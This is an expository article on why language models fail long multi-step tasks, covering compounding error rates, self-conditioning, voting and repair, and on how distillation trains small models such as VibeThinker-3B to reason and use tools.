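*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two abilities differently, by asking models 699 questions about images without letting them act. Some questions test spatial understanding, for example by showing one scene from several cameras. Others ask for a plan, such as what order to rearrange objects in. On the planning questions, Qwen3.5 scored 22.2% at 2B, 53.0% at 4B, 61.7% at 9B and 66.1% at 27B. On the spatial questions, it scored 15.1%, 27.0%, 29.7% and 39.0% at the same sizes, where guessing would give 10.4%. By this measure,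 small models are worse at seeing than at planning, the opposite of what Albinhassan and colleagues found.

The two results are compatible if the tests require different skills. Feng and colleagues' spatial questions include mirrors, hidden objects and conflicting viewpoints, while an ALFWorld agent mostly needs to know where each object is. On their planning questions, which require one complete answer, the 9B model came within five points of the 27B model. When the same models had to act turn by turn in VirtualHome, the 9B model completed 10.0% of tasks and the 27B model completed 62.5%. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a 9B model seems to fall further behind when carrying out a long series of actions than when planning one.

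## Why small error rates add up: the running-sum experiment

A model can be good at every step of a task and still fail most long tasks, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. If one mistake ruins the task, a model that gets 99% of steps right will finish 37% of 100-step tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right will finish 90%. The two would look nearly the same on a short test. This may partly explain why small models fall so far behind in simulated houses, but those tasks also require searching and planning, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from error rates alone. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect with a much simpler task in which models look up numbers and add them.

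### From step accuracy to horizon length

If a model's step accuracy is p at every step, its chance of completing H steps without an error is p^H. The horizon length is the number of steps at which that chance falls to a chosen success rate, s. Taking logarithms gives a formula for it:

p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, ln(s) is −0.6931. At 99% step accuracy, ln(p) is −0.01005, so the horizon is 69 steps. The table gives rounded horizons for other accuracies and for a 90% success rate.

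| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 21 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is roughly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99.8% to 99.9% doubles it, as does raising accuracy from 98% to 99%, but a test of a few hundred questions could easily miss the smaller improvement.

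Sinha and colleagues describe these gains as exponential, which is true only in a limited sense. An earlier sketch of the argument, the forum post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, also used the word, and a reader corrected it. The longest feasible task grows faster than linearly as accuracy rises, but not exponentially. It grows exponentially over time only if the error rate halves at regular intervals.

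That may be roughly what has happened. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, also uses a 50% threshold, but it measures a task by how long a person takes to do it. In 2025 it found that the time horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months. If the formula applies, a rise in step accuracy from 98% to 99%, then to 99.5% and 99.75%, could produce this pattern. Each gain is half the previous one but doubles the length of task a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests may give a false impression of slowing progress.

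The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. It does not describe how step accuracy depends on parameter count.

### A running total with the plan supplied

At the start of each run, the model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. It then receives one word per turn, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct total is 88 after "alarm" and 57 after "coach". The prompt includes worked examples, and in the main experiment the model must give the new total without writing out any reasoning.

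This setup removes two of the usual explanations for a large model's advantage. The model doesn't need knowledge of the world, because the dictionary is in the prompt. It also doesn't need to plan, because each turn specifies which number to add next. That leaves execution, which means carrying out a known plan without mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping track of the total while doing something else.

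Step accuracy measures only new mistakes. A step counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. For task accuracy, which determines the horizon, a run counts only if it has had no mistakes.

### Larger models lasted longer

The experiment used Qwen3 at 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B and Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B, with 100 runs per model. None was trained for the task. On the first turn, every model except the two 4B ones was almost always right. The first version of the study reported 100% single-turn accuracy for small models, which the latest version changes to "near-perfect".

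The models then diverged, with the larger ones in both families staying accurate for significantly more turns. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, although three or four sizes per family are too few to fit a scaling law. Even for the best model, Qwen3 32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, a horizon of 15 corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95.5%, which testing only the first turn would not have revealed.

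Qwen3 8B often wrote a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", in the space for the answer. The rules forbade this, so Sinha and colleagues counted it as an error even when the total was right. These formatting errors may explain some of the difference between the 8B model and the larger ones. They were less common in the other models, and the same pattern by size appeared in Gemma 3.

The number of steps matters less when each step is trivial. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3 8B a ledger with 400 records to process one at a time. The model had to number each record by adding one to its last number, and it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. It also had to recognise records it had already seen. Its error rate on this task rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second, partly because repeats in the second half could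 be hundreds of records apart. The 14B and 32B models made fewer of these errors. A model's horizon can therefore differ greatly between two parts of the same job.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In the running-sum task, step accuracy fell as runs went on, which contradicts the assumption that it stays constant. This could be because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict text, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

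To tell the two explanations apart, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length of the record stayed the same, and only the number of errors changed. Even when the record was fully correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Each increase in the share of errors lowered it further.

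Larger models handled long tasks better, but they were no less affected by their own earlier errors. In models that answered without reasoning, this effect, called self-conditioning, increased with size and also appeared in very large models. A large model's advantage on this task therefore can't come from resistance to its own mistakes.

A longer horizon must come from making the first mistake later, because horizon length counts only error-free runs. Self-conditioning, in which a model imitates its own earlier mistakes, can't shorten the horizon because there are no mistakes to imitate before the first one. It matters afterward, when the agent might still complete the rest of the task or go back and fix the mistake.

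Serval tested whether a model would fix such an error without help. Partway through the ledger, it changed one of Qwen3 8B's record numbers to 10 more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. When the harness added the true count to the start of every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. A small program that keeps count can make up for this weakness in an 8B model, as long as the program has the correct count.

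Extra text in the prompt can also cause errors. The model had counted perfectly before, but when Serval put a block of irrelevant prose before every record, its counting failed in every run. A list of the codes the model had already seen reduced its errors in recognising repeats, but also made its counting fail in every run.

### What reasoning changed

Qwen3 models can also write out their reasoning before answering. When they did, self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

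Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the text. The harness also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. In the reasoning Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer back to earlier turns. Asking a model to think step by step was not enough by itself, since Gemma 3, which had no comparable training, still self-conditioned when its record included written working with errors.

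Among models that reasoned first, larger ones still had an advantage. When each turn contained ten words to look up instead of one, the horizon still rose consistently with parameter count.

Written reasoning greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670B parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could not reliably add two numbers from the dictionary. DeepSeek-R1, which is about the same size as V3 but reasons first, could add more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and GPT-5 reached more than 2,100 in the latest version of the study, up from more than 1,000 in the first.

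These figures date from 2025, and newer models have replaced all those tested. Long tasks are still harder than short ones for later models, at least in some kinds of work. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate events in a 3D world. The scores of GPT-6 Astra, and of Claude Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code harness, fell to about a fifth of their short-task level when the simulation had 13 stages. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when the model ran in another harness, Codex CLI.

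### Why voting did not replace size

Running a small model several times and taking the most common answer might seem a cheap alternative to a larger model. If mistakes were independent, it would work very well. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, which gives a horizon of about 14 steps. At least two out of three independent answers would be right with probability

0.95^3 + 3 × 0.95^2 × 0.05 = 0.993,

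and the horizon would rise to about 95 steps.

Sinha and colleagues tried voting with Gemma 3 12B, sampling enough answers at each turn to use as many tokens as written reasoning. Accuracy improved only slightly. It stayed below that of a larger model answering once, and even further below that of the 12B model with written reasoning. This is probably because the mistakes are not independent. A model with a particular weakness will tend to give the same wrong total each time, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the answers share.

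Two other remedies had mixed results. In one, the model had to check its previous total before each new step. Gemma 3 did better at first, but the extra text soon filled its memory. Qwen3's reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes while checking. The other remedy, deleting older turns from the record, helped Gemma 3 12B considerably. Deletion works here because the model needs only the latest total, whereas an agent searching a house also needs to know which rooms it has already searched.

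### Does one error rate describe a model?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, fitted the compounding formula to nine models, six of them open models with 1.2B to 671B parameters. The tasks were keeping account balances, following a variable through a series of changes, editing a string, and a tool-use task called ToolQA. In ToolQA, the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant error rate fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. Per-step reliability rose with model size, but its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was only 0.36.

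The results for the open models on ToolQA show how success fell as the chain got longer:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

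On chains of two links, the 7B and 8B models matched the three largest. On chains of eight, they succeeded in about a tenth of attempts, compared with two thirds or more for the larger models. Sinha and colleagues would predict this pattern. At 16 links, the ranking by size no longer held, and the 7B model scored highest. All the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attempts per model at each length, so differences of a few attempts mean little.

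A single error rate fits some of these rows badly. Qwen2.5 72B's score of 87% at eight links implies a step accuracy of 98.3%, which would give 76% at 16 links, but the model scored 13%. Mittal also found that step accuracy fell within long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The paper also uses an average step reliability of 0.61 to project success rates for well-known benchmarks. It projects 42% for an eight-step task, but the formula gives about 2% (0.61^8). Averaging the separate curves of all the models could give a higher number, but that number would mostly reflect the best models rather than a typical one.

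Mittal's results on memory appear to conflict with those of Sinha and colleagues. In Mittal's tasks, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third when the model had the full record, and by half when the record was shortened. The tasks probably explain the difference. The running sum requires only the total from earlier turns, while shortening the record in Mittal's tasks may have removed working that the model still needed.

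Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, argue that parameter count is a poor guide to performance. They ran 6,000 trials with five models on tasks of 5 to 50 steps, and compared the models' written working with the correct working. The step at which a model made its first error predicted accuracy on each kind of task better than the model's size did. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, usually went wrong within four steps on a task that required updating seven variables. In the runs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, its first error came at step 18 on average.

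This is weak evidence against the importance of size. Three of the five models are closed, and their developers have not disclosed their sizes. The other two are Llama 3.3 70B and a much larger DeepSeek model, which did better on all three kinds of task. An early first error is also almost the same as low accuracy, so we should expect one to predict the other. All five models were already old, and none was a specialised reasoning model.

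A single model's horizon can vary widely between tasks. The step accuracies that Chapra and colleagues fitted imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 53 steps for updating variables, 9 for rearranging a grid and 5 for working out alliances among ten characters. A horizon therefore describes a model on a particular task, and a small model could have a longer horizon on easy steps than a large model has on hard ones.

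### Training can outweigh size

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes, with 15 open models from 1.5B to 1.1 trillion parameters. Each model received written arithmetic procedures to follow. The models again had a complete plan, but each step combined two earlier results, so they had to keep track of intermediate values. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures.

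The three models above 100B had the highest overall scores, between 56% and 60%. Among the smaller models, size did not reliably predict the score. OpenThinker2 7B scored 49%, higher than all six models between 14B and 30B, which scored from 12% to 47%. A version of Qwen3 4B trained for reasoning scored 39% and beat three of those six.

Size mattered more among models with similar training. The Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 4% at 1.5B parameters, 20% at 7B and 31% at 14B. OpenThinker2 7B scored 29 points higher than DeepSeek's 7B model. On this task, better training raised a 7B model's score more than doubling its parameters did.

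Some of the accuracy lost on long procedures has little to do with arithmetic. Answers in an unreadable format made up 29% of wrong answers at 5 steps and 43% at 95. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for all the intermediate steps but also said to output only the final answer. The models also made more mistakes in their working. Among the ten models that usually showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. The first error was most often an arithmetic slip, but using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step became more common as procedures got longer.

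The gap between larger and smaller models grew with task length in the running-sum experiment, but this is not a general rule. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested models on repetitive jobs such as sorting long lists of identifiers. As the jobs grew from a nominal 4,000 tokens to 128,000, the accuracy of a 122B Qwen model fell from 88% to 44%. At the longest setting, it was only three points ahead of a 35B model. Both models are larger than the small ones considered here.

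### When an agent can repair its mistakes

In many real tasks a mistake does not end the attempt. An agent that puts an apple in the wrong cupboard can take it out again. A simple extension of the formula shows how much this could matter. If an agent makes an error on a fraction e of steps and repairs a fraction r of its errors, the rate of lasting errors is e(1 − r), and the 50% horizon is about

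0.69 / (e(1 − r)).

An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If it repairs nine out of ten errors, it has the same chance of completing about 690 steps without an unrepaired error, as does an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. This estimate leaves out the extra steps that repairs take and applies only when errors are reversible.

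Agents often fail to make such repairs. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in 48% of failures in ALFWorld (the household simulation), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (a test of general assistants). These estimates depend on judgement, because it is hard to say which step of a realistic task was wrong, but they are consistent with the way weaker models repeat commands in text games.

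An agent's chance of recovering also depends on what is in its record. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined 319 cases in which an agent filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, had entered a wrong value. The study had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each case and measured the share of the next few entries needing attention that were right at the end. This share was 66% with an added note that named the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% with a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the record so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the plan itself still contained the wrong one.

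Deleting old errors therefore works well for the running sum but is risky for an agent whose actions have lasting effects. Both models in this test are large, so we can't tell from it whether a small model would use a truthful note equally well.

On real tasks as a whole, success seems to fall more slowly with length than the formula predicts. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had previously suggested that agents fail at a constant rate, much as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying each minute. Ord now thinks that the rate probably declines. One way to describe this is

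success at length t = 0.5^((t/T)^K),

where T is the 50% horizon and K is 1 for a constant rate and below 1 for a declining one. Suppose K is 0.6. An agent would then succeed in 84% of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon, compared with 93% under a constant rate. For tasks four times as long as its horizon, it would succeed in 20% instead of 6%.

A declining failure rate could come from agents becoming more careful as they go, from repairs, or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In a mixture, agents fail the hard tasks early, so the easy ones make up most of what is left. Panda and colleagues' averages show how strong the effect of a mixture can be. If every model failed at the constant rate implied by 63% accuracy at 5 steps, accuracy at 95 steps would be about 0.02%, not 20%. Their average combines long additions, which many models can do, with long multiplications, which few can.

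*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite, that for most of its ten models, success falls faster than compounding predicts. Qwen3 30B solved 76% of short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, where compounding would give 33%. But the average over all ten models fell only from 76% to 51%, where compounding would give 34%. Some agents also failed more often before finishing the first part of a longer task. Compounding can't explain these early failures, so the longer tasks were probably harder from the start.

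In the running-sum experiment, the model does the whole task in one long conversation. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tests a different design on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time. To have a 50% chance of getting a million steps in a row right, a model would need a step accuracy of 99.99993%. The system gave each move to a separate model call and took a vote among several answers. It completed more than a million steps without an error, using what the paper calls "relatively small non-reasoning models".

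Voting worked here, though it had barely helped in the running sum, because each call handled a single move and had no long record of earlier mistakes to imitate. The remaining errors were random enough for other answers to outvote them. The puzzle is unusually well suited to this approach, since a fixed rule determines every move and the position of the discs contains all the information the next call needs. Few tasks can be divided this cleanly, and on the others a small model has to make fewer mistakes to begin with.

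## Teaching small models to reason and use tools: VibeThinker-3B and Agent Distillation

Distillation can make a small model (the student) err less often by training it on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student can learn to copy the teacher's written reasoning. VibeThinker-3B was trained partly this way, and it solves competition mathematics about as well as models 200 times its size. The student can also learn to use a search engine and run code as the teacher does, which a 2025 method called Agent Distillation teaches to models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

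### Three ways to learn from a teacher

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The most detailed form of distillation trains the student to reproduce these probabilities. At position n of a text, let T_n(v) be the teacher's probability for token v, and S_n(v) the student's. For a text of L tokens, the loss is

(1/L) Σ_n Σ_v T_n(v) × ln(T_n(v) / S_n(v)).

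The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. Suppose a partial solution ends with "The next step is to". The teacher assigns 70% to "add", 20% to "subtract" and 10% to "check", while the student assigns 40%, 40% and 20%. The divergence is then 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.18. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this divergence.

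This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models rarely provide in full. Imitation needs only the teacher's text. The teacher writes a solution y, and the student learns to give each of its tokens a high probability:

−Σ_n ln S_n(y_n).

If the teacher wrote "add", the loss at that position is −ln(0.4), or 0.92. The student can't learn from a single solution that "subtract" was also reasonable. But averaged over many solutions, the imitation loss equals the divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher (0.80 in this example). Both methods therefore train toward the same student, but imitation needs more text.

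Both methods usually train the student on text it didn't write. When the student works alone, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose that at each step it has a 1% chance of making a mistake that puts it in a situation unlike anything in its training, and that it then gets every later step wrong. In a 20-step task, it will get about two steps wrong on average, compared with 0.2 if it recovered after each mistake. Without recovery, the expected number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length for short tasks like this one.

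On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher assess it. A common version of the loss is

(1/L) Σ_n Σ_v S_n(v) × ln(S_n(v) / T_n(v)),

where the text now comes from the student. This version also swaps the two models inside the sum. It penalises the student mainly for choosing words that the teacher considers unlikely, and much less for ignoring some of the teacher's alternatives, which suits a student too small to learn them all. The drawback is cost, because the teacher has to process everything the student writes during training.

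Imitation became a standard way to make small reasoning models after January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six distilled models of 1.5B to 70B parameters. DeepSeek trained the distilled models from Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning. The 32B distilled model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a 32B model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The gains did not carry over to every task, since the 70B distilled model did far worse at text games than the Llama model it came from.

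*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes *VibeThinker-1.5B*, a model much smaller than R1 that cost under $8,000 to develop. By November 2025, the model had scored higher than R1 on one test, the 2025 AIME.

### How VibeThinker-3B learned

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe its successor in *VibeThinker-3B*. The team, from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo, started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which Alibaba released in 2024, and changed it only through further training.

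VibeThinker-3B first learned by imitating solutions from larger models, which its developers do not name. They collected problems with checkable answers, generated variations on them, and sampled several solutions to each. They kept different valid solutions to the same problem and discarded wrong or repetitive ones. The model trained first on a broad mixture of mathematics, programming, science, conversation and instructions. It then trained on a harder subset of problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts, using solutions of at least 5,000 tokens.

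During this stage they saved many versions of the model. For each subject they chose the version that found the most valid solutions over several attempts, even if another was more accurate on the first attempt, and then merged the chosen versions into one model. They chose this way because the next stage was reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces it.

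In that stage, the model wrote several answers to each problem, and a program checked them. Training raised the probability of answers that did better than the group's average. A problem that the model always or never solves gives no signal, because all its answers are equally good. Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore weighted each problem by

w = exp(−γ × D(p, 0.5)),

where p is the share of correct answers, D measures its distance from one half, and γ is a positive constant. A problem that the model solves half the time has a weight of 1, and easier and harder ones count for less. Training covered mathematics, then programming, then science.

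The mathematics stage ended with a round that favoured short answers. For each correct answer i of length L_i, the reward changed from 1 to

1 + 0.2 × (s_i − s) / max|s_j − s|,

where s_i = 1/L_i, s is the average of these values over the correct answers, and the maximum is over the same answers. If one correct answer took 10,000 tokens and another 20,000, their rewards became 1.2 and 0.8. The total stayed the same and wrong answers still earned nothing, so the model could not gain by being brief and wrong.

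Training a model on one subject after another can weaken its skill in the earlier ones. To combine the skills, Xu, Liu and colleagues collected correct solutions from the mathematics, programming and science versions of the model and trained a single model to imitate them. They favoured solutions to which this model had given a fairly low probability, since it had more to learn from those. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following instructions, such as using a required format or number of items.

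It is unclear which of these steps mattered most. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the developers did not remove each step in turn to measure its effect, and did not publish the total computing time.

### Scores against much larger models

The table compares VibeThinker-3B with a general model of similar size and with four large models from late 2025 and early 2026. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench v6 and OJBench have programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

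| Model | Parameters | AIME26 | IMO-Answer-Bench | LiveCode-Bench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4B | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
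| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the scores on AIME26 are practically equal. On IMO-AnswerBench, which separates the models better, VibeThinker-3B trails the four large models by 2 to 7 points but beats Qwen3.5 4B by 28. On OJBench it is 10 to 20 points behind the large models. Raschka also notes that the other models' scores come from their developers' reports and public leaderboards rather than one shared harness, so small differences mean little.

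The developers also published higher scores, including 97.1 on AIME26, that use much more computation. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, picks out five important claims from each, and tries to refute them. A solution's weight is the share of its claims that are not refuted, raised to the fifth power, and the final answer is the one whose solutions have the highest total weight. A solution with one refuted claim has a weight of 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so three such solutions count for slightly less than one with no refuted claims. Writing 32 solutions takes a 3B model about as much arithmetic as a dense 96B model would need for one solution of the same length, and checking the claims adds to that.

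### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

VibeThinker-3B comes close to the large models in mathematics but trails them by 12 to 22 points on GPQA-Diamond. Xu, Liu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain this difference. They suggest that checkable reasoning relies on a limited set of procedures, such as searching, testing conditions, correcting errors and combining results, which a compact model can learn and reuse on many problems. Knowledge of the world, by contrast, consists of a huge number of separate facts, and a model needs many parameters to cover them.

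The idea is plausible because the method for long division fits on a page and works for any two numbers, while knowing the capital of Peru doesn't help anyone work out the capital of Chad. The idea would also explain why a 27B model could equal GPT-5 on a broad index while scoring far lower on factual knowledge.

GPQA-Diamond is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because small models with other training do better on it. Qwen3.5 4B scored 76.2, six points above VibeThinker-3B. Microsoft's 14B Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 81.9, slightly above the 81.0 of a DeepSeek-R1 version nearly 50 times its size. VibeThinker-3B's low score may therefore be due as much to its training as to its parameter count. The questions also require reasoning, so they don't measure stored facts alone.

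The running-sum experiment is evidence against the claim about reasoning. It gave models all the facts and the whole plan, yet larger models still kept the sum correct for more steps, even when the models wrote out their reasoning, so they must have had some advantage besides knowledge. None of the models tested had VibeThinker's training. Testing VibeThinker-3B on the same task would show whether training can remove that advantage.

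Even if the hypothesis is right, a small model may still depend on large ones. VibeThinker-3B first learned from solutions written by larger models. Its scores show that a 3B model can have these skills, but not that it could have developed them without larger models.

### How long its answers are

The developers don't report an average answer length, but the model's answers appear to be long. The reinforcement learning stages allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On Hugging Face, the website that hosts the model, a user complained that the model often stopped before finishing its answer. The developers' account, WeiboAI, replied that hard logic problems may need a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens, even after the training that favoured short answers.

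Answers this long offset much of the computation a small model saves per token. Excluding attention, generating 60,000 tokens with VibeThinker-3B takes as much arithmetic as generating about 4,900 with DeepSeek-V3. The small model still uses less computation if the large one also reasons at length, as it usually must on olympiad problems.

Long answers are a bigger problem for an agent, which has to reason again at every step. If each of 20 steps used 7,000 tokens, the reasoning would total 140,000 tokens, more than the model's limit of about 131,000. The harness would have to delete old reasoning along the way.

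### New problems and familiar kinds of problem

A high score on a well-known test may mean the model has seen the problems before. Xu, Liu and colleagues removed training texts that shared runs of words with the tests, but a reworded problem would pass this filter. The data is also hard to trace. When a user asked why the model identified itself as DeepSeek, WeiboAI answered that some of the mathematics data came from open collections of mixed origin.

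The base model raises a similar concern. Researchers found in 2025 that even random or incorrect rewards improved Qwen models' scores on standard mathematics tests but did little for Llama 3.1 8B. One possible explanation they considered was that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. The base model can't have seen the AIME26 problems, because Alibaba released it more than a year before the competition. VibeThinker-3B also scored slightly higher on AIME26 than on the 2025 competition (94.3 against 91.4), whereas memorised answers would have favoured the older one. The data from later training stages could still include the 2026 problems in some form.

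The strongest evidence comes from eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Each contest had four problems, and VibeThinker-3B tried each problem four times, writing Python programs that had to pass hidden tests. It passed with 123 of 128 submissions (96.1%), compared with 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, training had ended before the contests, though the technical report does not give an end date.

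These 128 submissions cover only 32 problems. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came from one contest, in which seven other models also passed with 12 of 16 submissions, probably because all eight models failed the same problem. The ranking also differs from that on other programming tests. GLM-5, which beats VibeThinker-3B on both programming benchmarks in the table, passed with only 98 submissions here. The result is still good evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve new problems, though these were of a familiar kind, since contests reuse known techniques and the model had trained heavily on contest problems.

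It did less well on other kinds of problems. Another Hugging Face user gave it 80 small logic-grid puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house. The model used about 7,000 tokens per puzzle and gave a correct output on the first try for 54 of them. After retries, its accuracy was at most 85%, about the same as a compressed version of Qwen3.5 4B. For three puzzles, it failed to produce valid JSON after five retries. This is one informal test, but it bears directly on the hypothesis. The puzzles are checkable and need no outside facts, so a general reasoning ability should have given VibeThinker-3B a clear lead over an ordinary 4B model.

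In a thread titled *I tested this model*, a third user found it much worse than Qwen3.5 4B at turning research papers into linear algebra programs. The developers called this fair criticism and said they had focused on contest-style programming.

### A long proof is not an environment

A 60,000-token solution is a long chain of dependent steps, but completing one does not show that a 3B model such as VibeThinker-3B could also complete a long task as an agent. These mathematics tests check only the final answer, so the model can try an approach, notice an error and start again, using only more tokens. It repairs many of its own errors this way, which lets it complete longer chains of steps. An agent cannot always recover by reasoning for longer, because some actions, such as pouring away the last of the milk, cannot be undone.

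Training a model to write out solutions also gives it little practice in searching for missing information or interpreting feedback from an environment. It may even encourage the model to work out an answer when it should look it up.

On the model's information page, *VibeThinker 3B*, WeiboAI warns that its training included no tool calls or agent-style programming. In a Hugging Face thread titled *A masterpiece*, the developers added that they had not evaluated it as an agent and suggested that users train it for that purpose. One user tried this on a home graphics card and reported that the resulting model tended to overthink. It is still unclear how well VibeThinker-3B's reasoning would carry over to agent tasks.

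### Learning to search and run code

One remedy for a small model's lack of facts is to let it look them up. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about what $100 of Apple stock bought in 2010 would have been worth in 2020. A large model may remember the share prices and do the arithmetic correctly. A small model that has copied such an answer learns what the reasoning looks like, but it will not know the share prices of a different company. Learning to search for the prices and write a line of code to do the calculation would be more useful.

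Code also reduces the number of steps in which the model can go wrong. If it gets each addition right 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of adding 100 numbers correctly without code. If it can write a correct short program 90% of the time, it gets the sum right 90% of the time, however many numbers there are.

Kang and colleagues' method, Agent Distillation, is imitation applied to an agent's whole record. The teacher solves a problem in a series of steps, each with a thought r, an action a (a piece of Python code, which may call the search tool) and an observation o (the result). The student learns to reproduce the thoughts and actions:

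−Σ_t ln S(r_t, a_t | x, all earlier steps),

where x is the question. The earlier steps include the observations, but the student gets no training in writing them. If it did, it might learn to invent search results instead of waiting for real ones, much as some Claude models invented a game's replies.

The teacher was Qwen2.5 32B, and the students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. Kang and colleagues collected one teacher solution to each of 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems. They kept the correct solutions, which left about 2,000 examples, compared with DeepSeek's 800,000. Each agent could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and take at most five steps.

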